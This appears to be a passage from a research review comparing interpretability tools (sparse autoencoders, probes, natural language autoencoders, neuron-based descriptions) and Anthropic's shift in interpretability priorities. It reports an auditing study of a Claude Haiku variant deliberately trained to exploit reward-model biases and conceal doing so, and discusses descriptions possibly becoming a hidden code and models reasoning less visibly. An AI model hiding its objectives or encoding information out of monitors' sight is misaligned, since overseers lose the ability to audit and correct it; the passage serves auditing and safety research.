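direction = average x with the concept − average x without it

If the noise is equally common in both sets, this gives (1, 0), the concept's true direction. A contributor to the discussion of the DeepMind results reported that such directions had worked well for detection and steering in earlier experiments, while linear probe directions had not worked for steering. The method needs labelled examples too, and the direction it gives includes any accidental difference between the sets.

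SAEs could be more useful when no available data isolate the concept. Marks gives the example of a classifier that should infer people's professions from their biographies but has learned to use gender as a clue. If gender and profession always coincide in the training data, a probe cannot tell them apart. Someone who reads the features behind the classifier's decisions can pick out those related to gender and delete them. This worked, but deleting gendered words from the biographies also worked, which made Marks less confident that the method would succeed on harder cases. The method also relies on the person's reading of each feature, and a wrong label could lead them to delete the wrong one.

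### Discovering concepts nobody has named

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, who proved the recovery principle, defend SAEs on different grounds in a paper with two other researchers, *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026). The five accept that SAEs may be less effective for acting on known concepts, but argue that they are especially powerful for discovering unknown ones, and that this distinction separates the negative results from the positive ones. They propose using SAEs to audit AI systems and in the social and health sciences.

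The harmful-intent project provides some support. While preparing the data, Smith and colleagues compared each feature's average value on HarmBench and Alpaca prompts and inspected the features with the largest differences. One responded to question marks. Only Alpaca contained questions, so a probe could have learned to detect questions instead of harm. The researchers doubt they would have noticed this from linear probes alone. They removed such differences before the main comparison. This probably helped the linear probe, so the published scores understate what the SAE contributed.

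Kantamneni and colleagues found similar dataset faults without using an SAE, by running a linear probe over ordinary text and reading the passages with the highest scores. This weakens the case for SAEs, but training a probe still requires two labelled sets to compare. SAEs are more clearly useful for discovery when nobody knows which sets to compare.

Wrong labels do less harm in discovery than in detection. In discovery, a wrong label leads to a hypothesis that fails when someone checks it, whereas an alarm built on the same label would keep making errors. Wrong labels can still waste a lot of time in discovery, and a dictionary's average label score may not reveal the problem. Suppose 100 of a dictionary's 10,000 features have no clear meaning but are each active on 20% of tokens, while the rest are clear and each active on 0.1%. Then 99% of the features are clear, but about two thirds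 of those active on a typical token are not. Smith and colleagues therefore recommend weighting label scores by how often each feature is active.

Missing concepts are a more serious limit, because a user who does not know what to look for will not notice the gap. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden objective. Its developers had trained it on invented documents about biases in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases and conceal doing so. One bias was a preference for recipes with chocolate. An auditing agent had to find the common cause of the odd behaviours.

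In an earlier study, agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, including the invented documents, but failed with one trained without those documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their SAE on general text, and it did not reliably help the agents. It had features for individual biases, such as the one for chocolate, but none for the idea of reward-model bias that connected them. An SAE trained on the right documents can reveal the connection, but an auditor who has those documents can also search them directly. Searching the training data by meaning was already a strong alternative in Marks's earlier work on this kind of audit.

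### Natural language autoencoders

The main purpose of that study was to introduce a rival to the SAE. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes each activation in ordinary text instead of as a sum of features. It has two parts, both of which start as copies of the language model:

- The *verbaliser* receives an activation in place of a token and writes a description of it, which is less than 500 tokens long.
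- The *reconstructor* reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation.

The verbaliser and the reconstructor first learn from summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the text leading up to each activation. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that help the reconstructor match the activation more closely. The reconstructions explain 30% to 40% of the variance after the first stage and 60% to 80% after the second.

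The objective does not require the descriptions to be true or readable, so in principle they could become a code that only the reconstructor can decode. The researchers tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, or translating them into French, before giving them to the reconstructor. Explained variance fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

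With an NLA, nobody has to label features afterwards, but its descriptions often contain invented details about the input, and further training did not make this less common. For a text about Korean history, one description named a historical source that the text did not mention. Statements about broad themes were more reliable than statements about details, and statements that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Researchers can test an SAE feature's label on thousands of passages and then reuse it, whereas an NLA produces a new description every time.

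An NLA also has no fixed dictionary, so a rare concept does not need its own feature. In the audit of the modified Haiku, agents with an NLA found the common cause without access to the training data. The NLA had an advantage over the SAE because it started from the weights of the audited model, which had already learned from the invented documents. Coverage also depended on the layer. An NLA two thirds of the way through the model mentioned individual biases but not reward models.

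A case from Claude Opus 4.6 is more persuasive because the researchers confirmed it independently. An early version sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one conversation, the descriptions referred to Russian well before the answer began, and even before the prompt mentioned vodka. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples in which only the prompts had been translated into English.

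NLAs take a lot of compute to train and run. For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning stage of training took 36 hours on 16 H100 GPUs. Using an NLA to describe every token in a 10,000-token conversation could take nearly 5 million output tokens. A company that wants to screen every prompt for harmful intent would do much better with a linear probe, and could use an NLA only for the few conversations that need investigation.

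### The return to individual neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) question whether a learned dictionary is needed to describe a language model's computation. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, they found that neurons in the MLP, the part of each layer that processes every token separately, give as sparse a description as SAE features do.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), at the interpretability company Goodfire, reached a similar conclusion in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each run of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had one main function, judging by how they interact with other parts of the network. AI agents wrote descriptions that predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would be strongly active in a passage. However, the test used random text for comparison,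 so a label that is too broad could still score well.

In the Goodfire essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata challenges superposition. Early evidence for superposition included a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata attributes such mixtures mainly to flaws in the model's design and weak research tools. After ordinary improvements to the design, with no change in the model's size or training data, at least 99% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. In smaller versions, neurons responded to broader categories, such as all cars, rather than to unrelated things.

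In an essay, Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activity as separate cases and estimates that about 90% of these cases in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The 90% estimate comes from preliminary audits and depends on how much weak activity one counts and what one considers a single job. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis.

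Even if every neuron had a single, clear function, that would not rule out superposition in the residual stream, from which many SAEs learn. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 MLP neurons, and each adds its own direction to a stream with 4,096 dimensions, so those directions have to overlap. The new results are stronger evidence against the idea that neurons combine unrelated concepts arbitrarily than against superposition in the residual stream.

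In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme, found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts to the residual stream at the same time in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. But a neuron can respond to unrelated subjects at different times. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" when the text concerns John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords, and also when the text is a question about who wrote the last of the four Gospels. The neuron's effect on the output is clear, but an alarm for hacking tools based on it would also go off on questions about the Bible.

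In the companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested neurons on practical tasks. They chose the neurons by their descriptions, the passages that activate them and their effects on the output, without labelled examples. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with the neurons worked about as well as steering with trained methods. A trained classifier is therefore still the better detector for the company with a known concept and plenty of examples.

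Neurons need no dictionary training, which is one of the largest costs of SAEs. They are also part of the model's own computation, so there is no reconstruction error. But someone still has to describe them. Describing all of Llama's neurons would cost about $90 at the basic price of $0.0002 each, but roughly $180,000 to $780,000 at the prices Parkhamchuk and Payne paid for their agent. A concept may also be spread over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although most of those neurons represented related concepts.

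### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic had long aimed to break models down completely into interpretable parts, and its SAEs for Claude were a step towards that. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey explained that Anthropic's interpretability team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so their output reveals less about what they are doing. Another is the growing number of incidents in which investigators needed to find out why Claude or another system had behaved badly.

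Fully explaining a model's mechanisms had also proved difficult, while work on translating activations into text was making progress. Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on such tools, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.
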